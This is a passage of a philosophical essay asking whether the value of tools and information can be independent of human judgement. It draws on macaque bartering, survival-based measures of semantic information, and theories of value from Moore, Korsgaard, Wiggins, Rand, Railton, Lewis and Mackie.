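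Researchers ranked the objects that macaques stole by how often people bargained to get them back. People bargained for 8 per cent of empty containers, such as camera bags and bottles, 76 per cent of shoes, 91 per cent of glasses, and 99 per cent of electronic devices and wallets. Adult and adolescent macaques took more of the objects that people wanted back, while juveniles showed no clear preference. Because the macaques might have taken whatever was easiest to steal, the researchers also put pairs of objects on a tray. Adults chose glasses or a phone over a hat or a shoe in 70 of 80 trials, and juveniles did so in 45 of 80, which is close to chance.

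Older macaques also bargained harder over more valuable objects. They waited for more offers of food before returning glasses or a phone than a hat or a shoe, and adults more often turned down the food they liked least. Leca and colleagues conclude that this may be the first example of a culturally maintained token economy among free-ranging animals. *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* argues that an economic account leaves out the time between theft and trade, when a macaque holds the object or plays with it. A macaque that enjoys playing with a shoe gets some use value from it, but this would not explain why adults prefer the objects that humans most want back.

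A macaque can't eat a wallet, so what it gets in exchange for one depends on humans. The tourist may want the wallet back for the banknotes in it, in which case the macaque gets its egg because of the shared expectations that make banknotes worth having. A short-sighted tourist, however, would want stolen glasses back even if money did not exist. In both cases the macaque is collecting a ransom. The staff accept the glasses to return them to their owner, whereas a grocer accepts a banknote to spend it elsewhere.

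Whether the stolen objects count as money depends on the theory. A stolen phone comes close to being money under the incentive theory of Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, if macaques count as people, because the macaques take it to exchange it. It is not money under Menger's account, because the staff do not take it to pass it on. It is not money under Searle's theory either, because the macaques and the staff share no rule that gives phones the status of a means of payment.

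Suppose, however, that the temple closed and the macaques began trading fruit for shells among themselves. The shells would then have exchange value without any *human* social construct, but that value would still depend on a social construct among the macaques. The crow's hook, by contrast, would still catch grubs if every human and every other crow disappeared.

### What is a memory worth to a bird?

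A hook helps a crow eat, and eating helps it stay alive. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use staying in existence as a general standard of value, though they apply it to information rather than tools. They want to distinguish information that matters to an organism from information that is merely stored in it. Their method has five steps.

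1. Divide the world into a system, such as a bird, and its environment, such as a forest, and choose a time span.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system still exists at the end of that time. They call this its viability.
3. Work out the viability if nobody interferes.
4. Scramble the information that the system has about its environment and leave everything else alone. In a thought experiment, this could mean swapping birds between forests, so that each bird still has a memory but it is a memory of the wrong forest.
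5. Work out the viability again, and subtract it from the first figure.

The value of the information is therefore the viability with the information intact minus the viability after scrambling it:

Δ*V* = *V*(*p*) − *V*(*p̂*).

Here *p* stands for the probabilities of the system's possible states at the end of the time span, and *p̂* for the same probabilities after scrambling.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly measure viability by negative entropy, which is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state and falls as the probability spreads over more states. They chose it partly because a bacterium's atoms can form vastly more dead arrangements than living ones, so a bacterium that could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead. But high negative entropy doesn't guarantee life, because a dead thing can also stay in an orderly state. They acknowledge this weakness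 and mention a simpler alternative, the probability that the system is still in a state where it can maintain itself. Biologists can't list all such states for a real bacterium, but for a simple example this measure is the chance of survival.

Take a bird that has hidden its winter food under one of four trees, each equally likely, and has time to search under only one. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the winter if it finds the food and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. With its memory intact it goes to the right tree, so its viability is 0.9. With its memory scrambled it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right tree, and its viability is

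¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3.

The memory is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points of survival.

The example can also show how much of the bird's information matters. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so knowing which of four trees hides the food takes two bits. Remembering which of eight songs its neighbour sang last spring takes three more. Scrambling those three bits leaves the bird's chance of survival at 0.9, so they have no value by this measure, even though its brain stores them just as accurately. If the bird remembers only that the food is under one of the two northern trees, it has one useful bit and survives with probability 0.5. The first useful bit raises its chance of survival by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, so the value per bit is not fixed.

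Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better if someone scrambled its senses. A rock's information about its field has almost no value, because swapping rocks between fields would hardly change how fast they crumble. A hurricane needs a flow of heat from the sea to keep going, but it would last about as long if it were moved to a different patch of equally warm sea, so it too gains very little from information about where it is.

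In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a simulated forager that burns fuel, looks for food and dies when its fuel runs out. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime and scrambled its information by making its sense of direction less accurate. Small errors hardly mattered, but beyond a certain point its lifetime fell sharply because it missed food it had detected. For example, if the forager can spot food two metres away and grab anything within one metre of its path, it can set off up to 30 degrees in the wrong direction and still reach the food (2 × sin 30° = 1). Knowing the direction to within 30 degrees either way narrows it to a sixth of the circle, which is about 2.6 bits of information, and any further precision is nearly useless to the forager.

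None of these calculations uses a price, law or agreement, and the same subtraction could be used for a tool by comparing a crow's chances of survival with and without its hook. But the method does not separate social from non-social sources of value, and much of what helps a creature survive may depend on society. A macaque that knows which stolen objects tourists will give food to get back may eat better, so this knowledge could score well even though it is about human habits. Knowing how to use money may likewise help a person in a city live longer.

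### Who chose survival?

The calculation for the bird covered one winter. The bird's memory would be worth nothing over an hour, because the bird would not starve that quickly without it, or over a hundred years, because the bird would be dead either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing a time span that suits the system, which for humans lies somewhere between a tenth of a second and a century. That rules out unreasonable choices but leaves a very wide range.

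The choice of system can determine whether information has positive or negative value. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so the information that a bear is at the hive can lower the bee's own chance of survival while raising the colony's. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the method to a larger system, a model planet and its biosphere. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could choose the system and time span objectively by looking for those that give information the greatest value. But using this rule is also a choice, and they leave open which of their measures it should maximise.

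Value can also be defined by standards other than survival. A male redback spider that follows a female's scent often gets eaten while mating. The scent is bad for his survival but good for his number of offspring, which is what an evolutionary biologist would count. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) proposes a measure based on whether information can change a system's future, with no special role for survival. It would apply to systems, such as neural networks, that may have no strong connection to survival.

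Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that viability in their framework is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They defend this choice partly by arguing that a system must almost always stay in existence to achieve anything else. This is a sensible reason to measure survival, but it makes survival valuable as a means. The bird's memory would then be valuable because it helps the bird survive to do something else, and the method does not identify what that is or measure its value.

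### Do organisms set their own standard?

A better reply is that scientists discover the standard of survival in organisms rather than impose it on them. A bacterium's chemicals build the membrane that holds them together, and if this activity stops, the bacterium falls apart. A stone, by contrast, lasts without doing anything to maintain itself. Because of this difference, a tradition of research that Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe treats self-maintenance as an organism's own goal. Unlike functions in Ruth Millikan's theory, this goal does not depend on ancestry, so a bacterium assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have it too.

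*The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) takes this view further, holding that viability emerges from how an organism and its environment behave together. Kolchinsky, a co-author, had earlier said with Wolpert that the scientist determines viability. Death gives the newer idea some support. A living bacterium can recover from many small disturbances, but once it has broken down it does not put itself back together. Which states allow recovery is a fact about the bacterium, and a scientist can be wrong about it.

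However, a hurricane also keeps itself going for a while and does not re-form once it has broken up. If self-maintenance were enough to set a standard, warm water would be good for hurricanes in the same sense that sugar is good for bacteria. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that organisms actively use information to keep themselves going, as when a bacterium senses food and swims towards it, whereas a hurricane may persist without doing so. This physical difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should decide whether something can be good for a system, since both break down without what sustains them, whether or not they can look for it.

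The reply also doesn't remove the choice between the bee and its colony, because both maintain themselves, but it does make that choice less arbitrary. On this view, the sting is bad for the bee and good for the colony. The male spider is a harder case, because survival and reproduction conflict within a single animal. Bartlett and colleagues count survival, growth and replication all as goals of living things, but having several goals doesn't give an organism a rule for weighing them against each other.

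The way organisms are built can thus support claims about relational value. A critic can still object that biology shows only what keeps a bacterium alive, and that calling this "good" adds a judgement. A defender can answer that "good for the bacterium" means only that something keeps it alive, and that the phrase is useful because people can be right or wrong about whether sugar or poison is good for it. This standard also applies to harmful organisms. Information that helps a tuberculosis bacterium survive is good for the bacterium and bad for the patient, and the standard gives a doctor no reason to side with the patient.

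## What would a value independent of human judgement have to be?

A doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with pneumonia helps the patient and kills the bacteria in the patient's lungs. Hardly anyone thinks the harm to the bacteria cancels out the benefit to the patient, and most people would say the doctor is right regardless of anyone's opinion. They have in mind a stance-independent value, one that holds whatever anyone believes, wants or feels about it.

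### Five demands

People who look for such a value usually want five things from it.

1. It must stay fixed when opinions change.
2. It must be possible for everyone to be wrong about it.
3. It must give people reasons to act.
4. People must be able to discover it.
5. It must yield verdicts about actual things, such as medicines and machines.

A value can meet one of the first two demands and fail the other. Everyone in a town can be wrong about the purchasing power of money, as when nobody has noticed inflation, but purchasing power still shifts when expectations do. Money therefore meets the second demand and fails the first. If "valuable" meant "what most people valued on 1 January 2000", it would meet the first demand, because no later change of opinion could alter what was valuable, but fail the second, because most people could not have been wrong on that day. A thing's value can change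 and still meet the first demand. When bacteria become resistant to penicillin, for example, the drug does less for patients, whatever anyone thinks of it.

The third demand is the hardest to combine with the others. A crate's mass doesn't depend on opinion, everyone can misjudge it, and scales can measure it. But nobody has a reason to rescue a crate from a fire just because it is heavy. Nor do the hours of labour or joules of energy that went into making something give anyone a reason to value it, even when we can measure them exactly.

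Three objects help to compare the main theories: a vial of penicillin, a small aeroplane that carries doctors and patients to and from remote villages, and a ten-dollar note.

### A thing on its own

G. E. Moore's theory would make value most independent of human judgement, because it allows a thing to be good without being good for anyone. In *The Ideal* (reproduced by Standard Ebooks), the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tests for intrinsic value by imagining a thing in complete isolation, because people easily suppose that whatever they cannot do without must be good in itself. Moore thought they made this mistake about freedom, which may be necessary for anything very good to exist but which he considered worthless on its own.

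All three objects fail the test. In an otherwise empty universe, penicillin has no infection to cure, the aeroplane has nowhere to go and the note has nothing to buy. The penicillin would still have the chemical structure that kills bacteria, and the aeroplane would still have wings that could lift it through air, but the note would have no purchasing power, because that was never a physical property of the paper.

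Moore thought some things would keep their value in isolation. Henry Sidgwick, an older Cambridge philosopher, had written that no one would consider it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. In a passage available from Project Gutenberg, Moore replies by imagining two worlds that no human being will ever see. One has the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets anyone can picture, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that someone who could do nothing better would have a duty to bring it about. On this view, a graceful aeroplane or a finely engraved banknote might have a little intrinsic value for its looks, but none for flying or buying things.

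In 1903, Moore thought that unseen beauty had value, though negligible compared with the value of enjoying beauty, and he later abandoned the idea that it had any. According to *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018), Moore suggested in his *Ethics* (1912) that nothing is intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience.

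Friendship and the enjoyment of beautiful objects passed Moore's test most clearly. Both require minds, but he didn't think their goodness was a matter of opinion. If two friends came to regard their friendship as a waste of time, it could still be good. A value can therefore need a mind to exist and still not depend on what any mind judges.

Moore also held that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. Feeling the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has little value without hearing the notes, and someone who hears the notes without following the melody or harmony misses most of what is good. Appreciating the symphony requires both hearing and feeling, and is worth far more than either alone. A pilot's delight in how an aeroplane handles might be valuable in the same way. The aeroplane would then contribute to something good in itself without being good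 in itself.

### Can "good" be defined?

Moore argued that no one could define goodness in other terms. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of the same book, he considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". This is cleverer than equating the good with whatever people want. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without desiring to desire it.

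Moore replied that someone who accepts that we desire to desire a thing can still sensibly ask whether it is good to do so. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", the question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire it?", and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. The same reasoning applies if "good" is defined as "life-prolonging". A doctor can be certain that penicillin will prolong a patient's life and still ask whether that would be good, for instance if the patient is in agony and wants to die. Philosophers call this the open question argument because such questions always seem open. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from anything that science studies.

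*Moore's Moral Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) sets out the best-known objection. Before chemists analysed water, people could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O. The question was open, yet water and H₂O are the same substance. Similarly, "good" and "pleasant" might be different concepts that refer to a single property.

Moore's defenders answer that "water" means something like "whatever stuff explains how lakes and rivers behave", which leaves chemists to discover what that stuff is. "Good" seems to leave nothing similar for science to identify. Critics can reply that this only describes how the word strikes people at first, and philosophers have reached no consensus. The argument is better evidence about what people mean by "good" than about what goodness is. But it does require anyone who offers a physical measure of value to argue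 separately that more of what they measure is better. For example, a count of the years of life that penicillin has saved cannot by itself establish that more years are better.

Moore's own theory does not easily meet the requirement that people be able to discover value. He thought people know by intuition what is good in itself, meaning only that they don't infer it from anything else, and he accepted that intuition can be mistaken. People who disagree therefore have very little they can check. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about whether beauty that no one sees has value, and Moore later changed his mind.

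### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive killing every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Many people feel that he acts wrongly even though no human will suffer for it. Philosophers often take this reaction as evidence that living things have value in themselves.

Lamb shows that Routley originally used the case for a more limited purpose, to argue against the principle that people may do as they wish if they neither harm others nor do themselves irreparable harm. The last man meets both conditions, at least if painlessly killing animals and plants does not count as harming others. If he still acts wrongly, the principle is false. Routley did not mention intrinsic value in that paper, and the argument doesn't need it, since the man might be acting wrongly only because he destroys things for fun.

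A second example rules out spite as the explanation. A large population knows that radiation has left everyone unable to have children. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep everybody occupied. For someone who still thinks they act wrongly, the value of the animals and forests becomes a more natural explanation of the wrong.

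Don Mannison, one of Routley's early critics, argued that a world without valuers has no values. He also objected that the example relies on a feeling that some people do not share, and that a survey would reveal only how many do. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley argue that nobody can tie value to human beings just by defining it that way, because "value" already has a meaning and ordinary usage does not include that restriction.

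That is a fair answer to an argument from definition, but O'Neill's point about the rainforests also applies to the last man. Readers may condemn him because they care now about what will outlive humanity, so their reaction isn't evidence that forests would be valuable if no one had ever cared about anything.

The example provides even less support for the independent value of tools. Suppose the last man also pours away the penicillin, wrecks the aeroplane and burns the note. Few people would mind about the note. Some might regret losing the aeroplane, much as the philosopher Stanley Benn thought art lovers would regret the destruction of great works even if humanity were certain to die out on Christmas Day. But they would regret it as the loss of an achievement, since nobody would be left to fly it.

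### The miser and the undiscovered drug

Penicillin fails Moore's test because the test removes the patients, so it would be odd to conclude that the drug's value is a matter of opinion. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012) helps to explain why this conclusion doesn't follow, by distinguishing between valuing a thing as an end and its being good in itself.

In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) gives the example of a miser who values money for its own sake. The miser's attitude makes money an end for the miser, but it does not give the notes any value. If the currency collapsed, the miser might value the notes as much as before but be unable to buy anything with them.

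Langton also amends Korsgaard's scheme, in which "instrumental" describes how people value things. Langton argues that a thing can have instrumental value without anyone valuing it. Her example is penicillin in the thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do. A person dying of pneumonia in 1900 got no benefit from a drug that nobody had yet isolated, so the claim has to be about what penicillin would have done for anyone who took it. That still meets the first two demands, because the drug could have cured people when no doctor knew of it, and it had that power before Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928.

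Value can therefore be objective without being intrinsic. Langton notes that Moore himself allowed this. Anyone who wants an objective value for tools can look for it in how a tool affects some creature's life, rather than in the tool considered in isolation.

### What creatures need

Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that everything good must be good for someone, mainly a human being or another animal. On her view, value came into existence with life. She compares tools to prostheses, because a good hammer makes a person good at driving nails. The same hammer is no use to a fish, and to be good for a person it must be heavy enough for the nail and light enough for the user's arm.

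Penicillin's value to a patient similarly depends on facts about two kinds of organism. The drug stops many bacteria from building their cell walls, and it does little harm to human cells because they have no such walls. Nobody has to know or approve of these facts for penicillin to have that value.

Philosophers have often explained this kind of value through need. Aristotle made need the true measure of goods in exchange. In the *Metaphysics*, he called food and breathing necessary because an animal cannot live without them. He also called something necessary if some good cannot come about, or some evil go away, without it, such as taking medicine to get well or sailing to the island of Aegina to collect money.

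David Wiggins gave a more exact account in *Claims of Need* (1985). In the sense that matters most to him,

*A* needs *x* = given how things actually are, *A* will avoid harm only if *A* has *x*.

Wiggins contrasts this with needing something for a particular purpose. Someone who wants a £200 suit needs £200 to buy it, but it doesn't follow that they need £200, because they may not need the suit.

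The difference between needs and wants matters for the second demand. What people want depends on how they think of a thing, so a villager who believes that pneumonia is a curse may want a charm and refuse an injection. But the villager's need depends on the infection, and everyone in the village, including the patient, could be wrong about it.

On this definition, a patient may not need penicillin in particular. If another antibiotic would work equally well, the patient needs one or the other. Suppose the patient lives 300 kilometres from the nearest hospital and will die unless treated within ten hours. A boat takes fifteen hours and an aeroplane takes an hour and a half, so the patient needs the aeroplane. If someone builds a road and an ambulance can make the trip in five hours, the patient no longer needs the aeroplane.

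A patient can also need the banknote. If the only pharmacy charges ten dollars for the drug and refuses credit, the patient will be harmed without the money, and this is as much a fact as the infection. If the pharmacy starts giving the drug away, the patient still needs the drug but no longer needs the note. Both needs are objective, but only the need for the note depends on the pharmacy charging for the drug and on what it accepts as payment.

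### What counts as harm?

Wiggins's definition relies on the idea of harm, and critics can object that this lets human judgement back in. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that the standard for whether an organism is sound or defective is the way its kind lives. An oak needs deep roots to stand up. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that shares the food but never joins the hunt has something wrong with it. Foot thought people judge human character and action in the same basic way, because human beings cannot live well together without things like promises they can rely on.

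A common objection is that the normal life of a species may be a poor guide to what is good for its members. If humans normally have children, a couple who choose not to might seem to be living defective lives. Foot denied this, because human good differs from animal good and people can have reasons for living differently. Her reply is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to biology, because someone must now work out which reasons are good, and observing the species will not settle that.

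Wiggins conceded that what counts as harm partly depends on standards that vary with time and place. Adam Smith's labourer, ashamed to appear without a linen shirt, suffers a harm that a Roman in the same clothes would not. Wiggins could add that a claim can be relative to a standard and still be true or false, and that standards vary much less for some harms than for others. On any serious account of human flourishing, dying of pneumonia at thirty is a harm to someone who had a good life ahead. Needs therefore give us a firm basis for judging the value of penicillin, and of an aeroplane when it carries the sick, but little basis for judging the value of the same aeroplane when it takes tourists to a beach.

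The demand for reasons is harder to meet. Korsgaard says that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to earn a living as an assassin, but this gives nobody a reason to train him. She therefore distinguishes what is good for someone from what is "just-plain-good", meaning what an agent decides, on reflection, is worth pursuing. A patient who wants to live already has a reason to take penicillin, but the doctor's reason to give it depends on regarding the patient's life as worth saving. Korsgaard thinks that people ordinarily have moral reasons to promote the good of one another and of other animals, but that those reasons do not follow just from the fact that something is good for somebody.

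### Ayn Rand's most rational mind

The novelist Ayn Rand wanted value to depend on life and also to rank whole technologies against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), she took survival as an organism's ultimate value and argued that an indestructible robot could have no values. She called value "intrinsic" if it lies in things regardless of whom they benefit, and "subjective" if people create it by their feelings. She used "objective" for a third option.

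In a passage reproduced by the Ayn Rand Institute, Rand distinguishes two kinds of objective value. A product's "socially objective" value is its market value, the sum of the judgements of everyone who trades at the time, each made in the context of that person's own life. Its "philosophically objective" value is what the most rational mind, with the greatest knowledge available in that field and period, would estimate it to be in a defined context. Rand thought that, by the second standard, we can prove that an aeroplane is immeasurably more valuable to man than a bicycle.

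The distinction explains how a lipstick manufacturer can grow richer than a maker of microscopes. Rand considered microscopes scientifically more valuable, but a stenographer struggling to make a living has no use for one, while a lipstick may give her confidence. If she needs a doctor, she can pay for the use of a microscope then. Rand argued that the market price reflects what products are worth to actual buyers, and that those buyers should not have to pay for what a greater mind would choose.

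Rand's comparison of the aeroplane and the bicycle is less convincing. A light aeroplane at 200 kilometres an hour covers 300 kilometres in an hour and a half, while a cyclist at 15 kilometres an hour needs twenty hours. But the cyclist can reach a pharmacy two kilometres away in eight minutes, which may be less time than the pilot needs to check the engine before take-off. Rand wrote that nobody can estimate anything in an undefined context, but the only context she gives here is "man at his best", which does not specify a destination.

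It is also unclear why Rand's definition needs the most rational mind. The mind may merely detect an existing value, a reading she encourages when she writes that people must discover the good and cannot invent it. The requirements of human life would then determine what is valuable, and the rational mind would register it as a good thermometer registers the temperature, without causing it. Her theory would be an account of needs, and she could leave the mind out of the definition.

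The other possibility is that the mind's judgement makes a thing valuable. Rand also wrote that the good is an evaluation a human mind makes by applying a rational standard to the facts. In *Economic Theory and Conceptions of Value (Part 1)*, Tarr, who is sympathetic to Rand, grants that her objective values can be construed as "subject-dependent", but stresses that they depend on a mind grasping facts, not on whims. On this reading, her standard is an idealised judgement.

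The two readings differ on the value of penicillin in 1900. It could already have cured pneumonia, but the most rational and best-informed doctor of the time had no reason to think so. If the needs of the patient's body determine its value, that doctor was missing something valuable. If the best judgement of the period determines it, penicillin had no philosophically objective value until medical knowledge improved, and the best minds of 1900 could not have been wrong about it. Rand's phrase about the knowledge of a given period favours the second reading, which fails the requirement that everyone can be wrong. A defender can keep value independent of judgement by taking the phrase as advice on how to estimate value and letting life determine the value itself, but this relies on the first reading.

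Even a perfectly rational mind could work out what a ten-dollar note is worth only by predicting what other people will give for it. Its estimate could differ from today's price, since it might foresee a collapse that traders have missed, but that estimate would still be a judgement about other people's expectations.

### What would people want if they knew enough?

Peter Railton made idealised judgement the centre of his theory. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest in that condition. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything relevant about the first one's body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. This better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. In general,

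*x* is good for *A* = a fully informed and rational version of *A* would want the actual *A* to want *x*.

The definition concerns what the informed person would want for their actual self. Without this detail, the definition would give absurd results for many tools. For example, someone who already knew every road would have no use for a map, but would still want their lost and ignorant self to have one.

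David Lewis proposed a related theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire a drugged daze without valuing it, because he does not desire to desire it. A thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis mainly meant imagining as fully and vividly as possible what it would be like. This is close to the definition that Moore had attacked in 1903, and Pigden recounts in *Desiring to Desire* that Lewis opened his talk by joking, "I am the person Moore warned you against". Lewis could answer Moore that a correct definition need not be obvious, since people can use a word well for years without being able to say exactly what it means.

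Penicillin has value on both Railton's and Lewis's accounts. On Railton's, a fully informed version of a patient in 1900 would have known what the drug could do, even though nobody knew it then, and would have wanted the actual patient to want it. Rand's best mind of the period, by contrast, is limited to what people knew at the time. On Lewis's account, people who vividly imagined suffocation and recovery would value recovery, so penicillin would be worth having as a means to it.

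The aeroplane's value varies more. Two villagers might both know exactly what flying is like, yet one might want to travel the world while the other prefers to stay at home. Railton can say that the aeroplane is worth more to the first. Lewis spoke of what "we" would value, and he accepted that the group might be small if people differed under ideal conditions. Under these theories, the beach holiday that an account of needs leaves out can therefore have value, but that value may differ from person to person.

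David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in the required way. To compare a test pilot's life with a nun's, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. But never having known another life may be part of what one of them is like. Living first as a pilot would change the experience of living as a nun. A person who forgot the first life before starting the second would still have to compare two sets of memories at the end, and a single point of view probably could not represent both accurately.

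This objection is serious if the theory is supposed to rank whole lives, but it matters much less for most tools. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and a patient choosing whether to take penicillin doesn't need to know what it is like to be a nun. A defender can therefore claim that choices that depend on a few facts have determinate answers, and admit that some larger comparisons may have none.

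Another objection is that the theory gets the explanation backwards. The imaginary, informed Lonnie would choose clear fluids because Lonnie is dehydrated, and the dehydration, not the choice, seems to make them good for him. Railton largely agreed. He held that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances explain what the informed Lonnie would want and also make the claim about his good true. On matters of health, this makes his theory very close to an account of needs. The two differ over John Rawls's example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If the man would still want to do this after learning everything about the alternatives, grass-counting is good for him on Railton's theory, whereas Foot could say that he is missing much of a good human life.

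Another objection to Lewis's theory is that human nature could change. Suppose a chemical in the water made everyone value cruelty, even when fully acquainted with it. Cruelty would then seem to have become good. One could reply that "we" means people as they actually are now, so cruelty would remain bad after the change. Lewis thought this reply only made the worry harder to express, because the altered people could define their own word in the same way. Informed wants are more stable than opinions, but they still depend on what people are like.

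More information would not make the banknote's value independent of convention either. If everyone on the island of painted pebbles knew everything about pebbles, bread and one another, a pebble could still buy either five loaves or nothing. Neither price depends on anyone being mistaken, so full information would not settle which one holds.

### Taking away society, then taking away the patient

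| Demand | Moore's intrinsic value | Needs and flourishing | Informed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed when opinions change | Yes | Yes, except where custom helps to define harm | Yes, unless people's informed wants change too |
| Everyone can be wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives reasons to act | Yes, according to Moore, but it is hard to explain why | To whoever has the need, and to others if they have reason to care | To the person whose wants they are, and to others if they have reason to care |
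| People can discover it | Only by intuition | Often, through medicine and biology | Often, through evidence and experience |
| Gives verdicts about actual things | Tools have almost none | Firm for medicines, weak for luxuries | For most things, but they differ between people |

Moore's theory makes value the most independent of human judgement but explains the least about technology. In the other two theories, tools have an objective value, and two changes to the patient's situation show what that value depends on.

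If the patient were alone on an island with the vial, a clean syringe and the knowledge of how to use them, the penicillin would work as it does in a hospital. The patient would need it, and a better-informed version of the patient would want it, even with no one else there to agree. The aeroplane would be useful only while the patient was well enough to fly it and it had fuel, because a lone owner could not replace the refinery or the mechanics. The ten-dollar note could not buy anything, though it might help to light a fire. Under a theory of needs or informed wants, a tool's value can therefore be independent of society, provided the tool can work without other people.

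If human bodies had never been vulnerable to bacterial infection, but the hospital, the airline and the banks were still in place, doctors might still stock penicillin out of habit and patients might still pay for it. It could therefore keep its price, but nobody would need it for their own health, and nobody who knew the facts would want it as a cure.

The being that benefits need not be human. Penicillin can treat a dog's infected wound. Moulds made penicillin long before people existed, and biologists generally think it helped them by killing bacteria that competed for their food. If so, penicillin was good for moulds in the sense that applies to any organism that maintains itself, though a mould wants nothing and Korsgaard might not count it as someone. On a planet where nothing had ever lived, penicillin could not have been good for anything.

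## Why do some people distrust appeals to objective value?

Some people doubt that anything could be worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. Others suspect that people call a value "objective" to make a custom look like a law of nature, or to overrule people who disagree. Most people with these doubts would still agree that penicillin cures pneumonia, and that a patient can need it whatever anyone thinks.

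### Mackie and the sheepdog trial

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by declaring that there are no objective values. He still thought that evaluations could be right or wrong relative to a standard. In one of his examples, a sheepdog trial has standards for a good performance, so the judges can give the prize to the wrong dog. Finlay (2008) notes in *The Error in the Error Theory* that Mackie took standards to be something like interests or wants. On this view, a hiker who wants to stay healthy can truly say that a filter with one-micron pores is a good one.

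Mackie attacked the idea that some values give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but a bored player can sweep the pieces off the board without being irrational. Mackie thought that when people call cruelty wrong, they mean that a cruel man has a reason to stop even if he enjoys cruelty, cares nothing for morality and knows nobody will ever catch him. That is a stronger claim than saying that cruelty breaks the rules of an institution.

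Mackie's best-known argument is that objective values would be too unlike everything else in the world to be credible. A Harvard lecture handout, *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), separates the question of what these values would be from that of how people could know them. Mackie's model was Plato's Form of the Good, which gives anyone who knows it "both a direction and an overriding motive". Ordinary facts, such as a crate's weight, do not move people to act by themselves, and people's eyes, ears and instruments seem unable to detect anything that would.

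Physicists also believe in strange things, including quarks and black holes, so strangeness alone doesn't rule out objective values. *The Argument from Queerness* therefore suggests reading the argument as a claim that we should believe only in things that help explain what we observe. Astronomers believe in black holes because they need them to explain how nearby stars and gas move. Values with built-in authority don't seem to explain anything comparable. If a woman stops a man from beating a dog, for example, her horror at the sight is enough to explain why she stepped in.

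Mackie also argued from moral disagreement. As MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) presents the argument, some societies insist on monogamy and others do not, and the best explanation for such disagreement is that there are no objective moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie thought it more likely that people's moral views follow from how they live than that some cultures are worse than others at perceiving moral facts.

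Disagreement alone proves little about whether values are objective. Cowie and Rowland, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on defending morality against sceptics, point out that people also disagree about the age of the Earth. Scientists put it at about 4.5 billion years and some believers at about 6,000, but the Earth still has an age. Ways of life explain much of this dispute, since many people who accept the lower figure learned it in a religious community. But scientists reached their figure by measuring the decay of radioactive elements in rocks and meteorites. Mackie can therefore ask what comparable evidence there is in a dispute about marriage. When people disagree about whether penicillin or a charm cures pneumonia, they can count who recovers. Studying how wives, husbands and children fare under monogamy and polygamy would probably settle only part of the argument about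 marriage.

Philosophers usually take Mackie to have concluded that nothing is morally right or wrong. Berker (2019) disputes this in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counting forty-six statements in Mackie's chapter that there are no objective values and none that there are no moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but that people make them, which would explain why he went on to argue about which ones to adopt. Finlay rejects the conclusion usually attributed to Mackie, arguing that even if everyone had believed that moral values have absolute authority, their moral claims could still have been true, just as people said true things about water when they thought it was an element.

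Accounts that base value on need avoid Mackie's objection that objective values would be strange, because a patient's need for penicillin involves only a drug, a bacterium and a pair of lungs. But they avoid it by giving up the authority that he objected to, since the need does not by itself give someone who does not care about the patient a reason to help.

### Do standards of evidence have the same problem?

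Anyone who wants to defend the authority itself can follow Mackie's advice to his opponents and look for "companions in guilt", meaning another set of beliefs that the same argument would refute but that hardly anyone is willing to give up.

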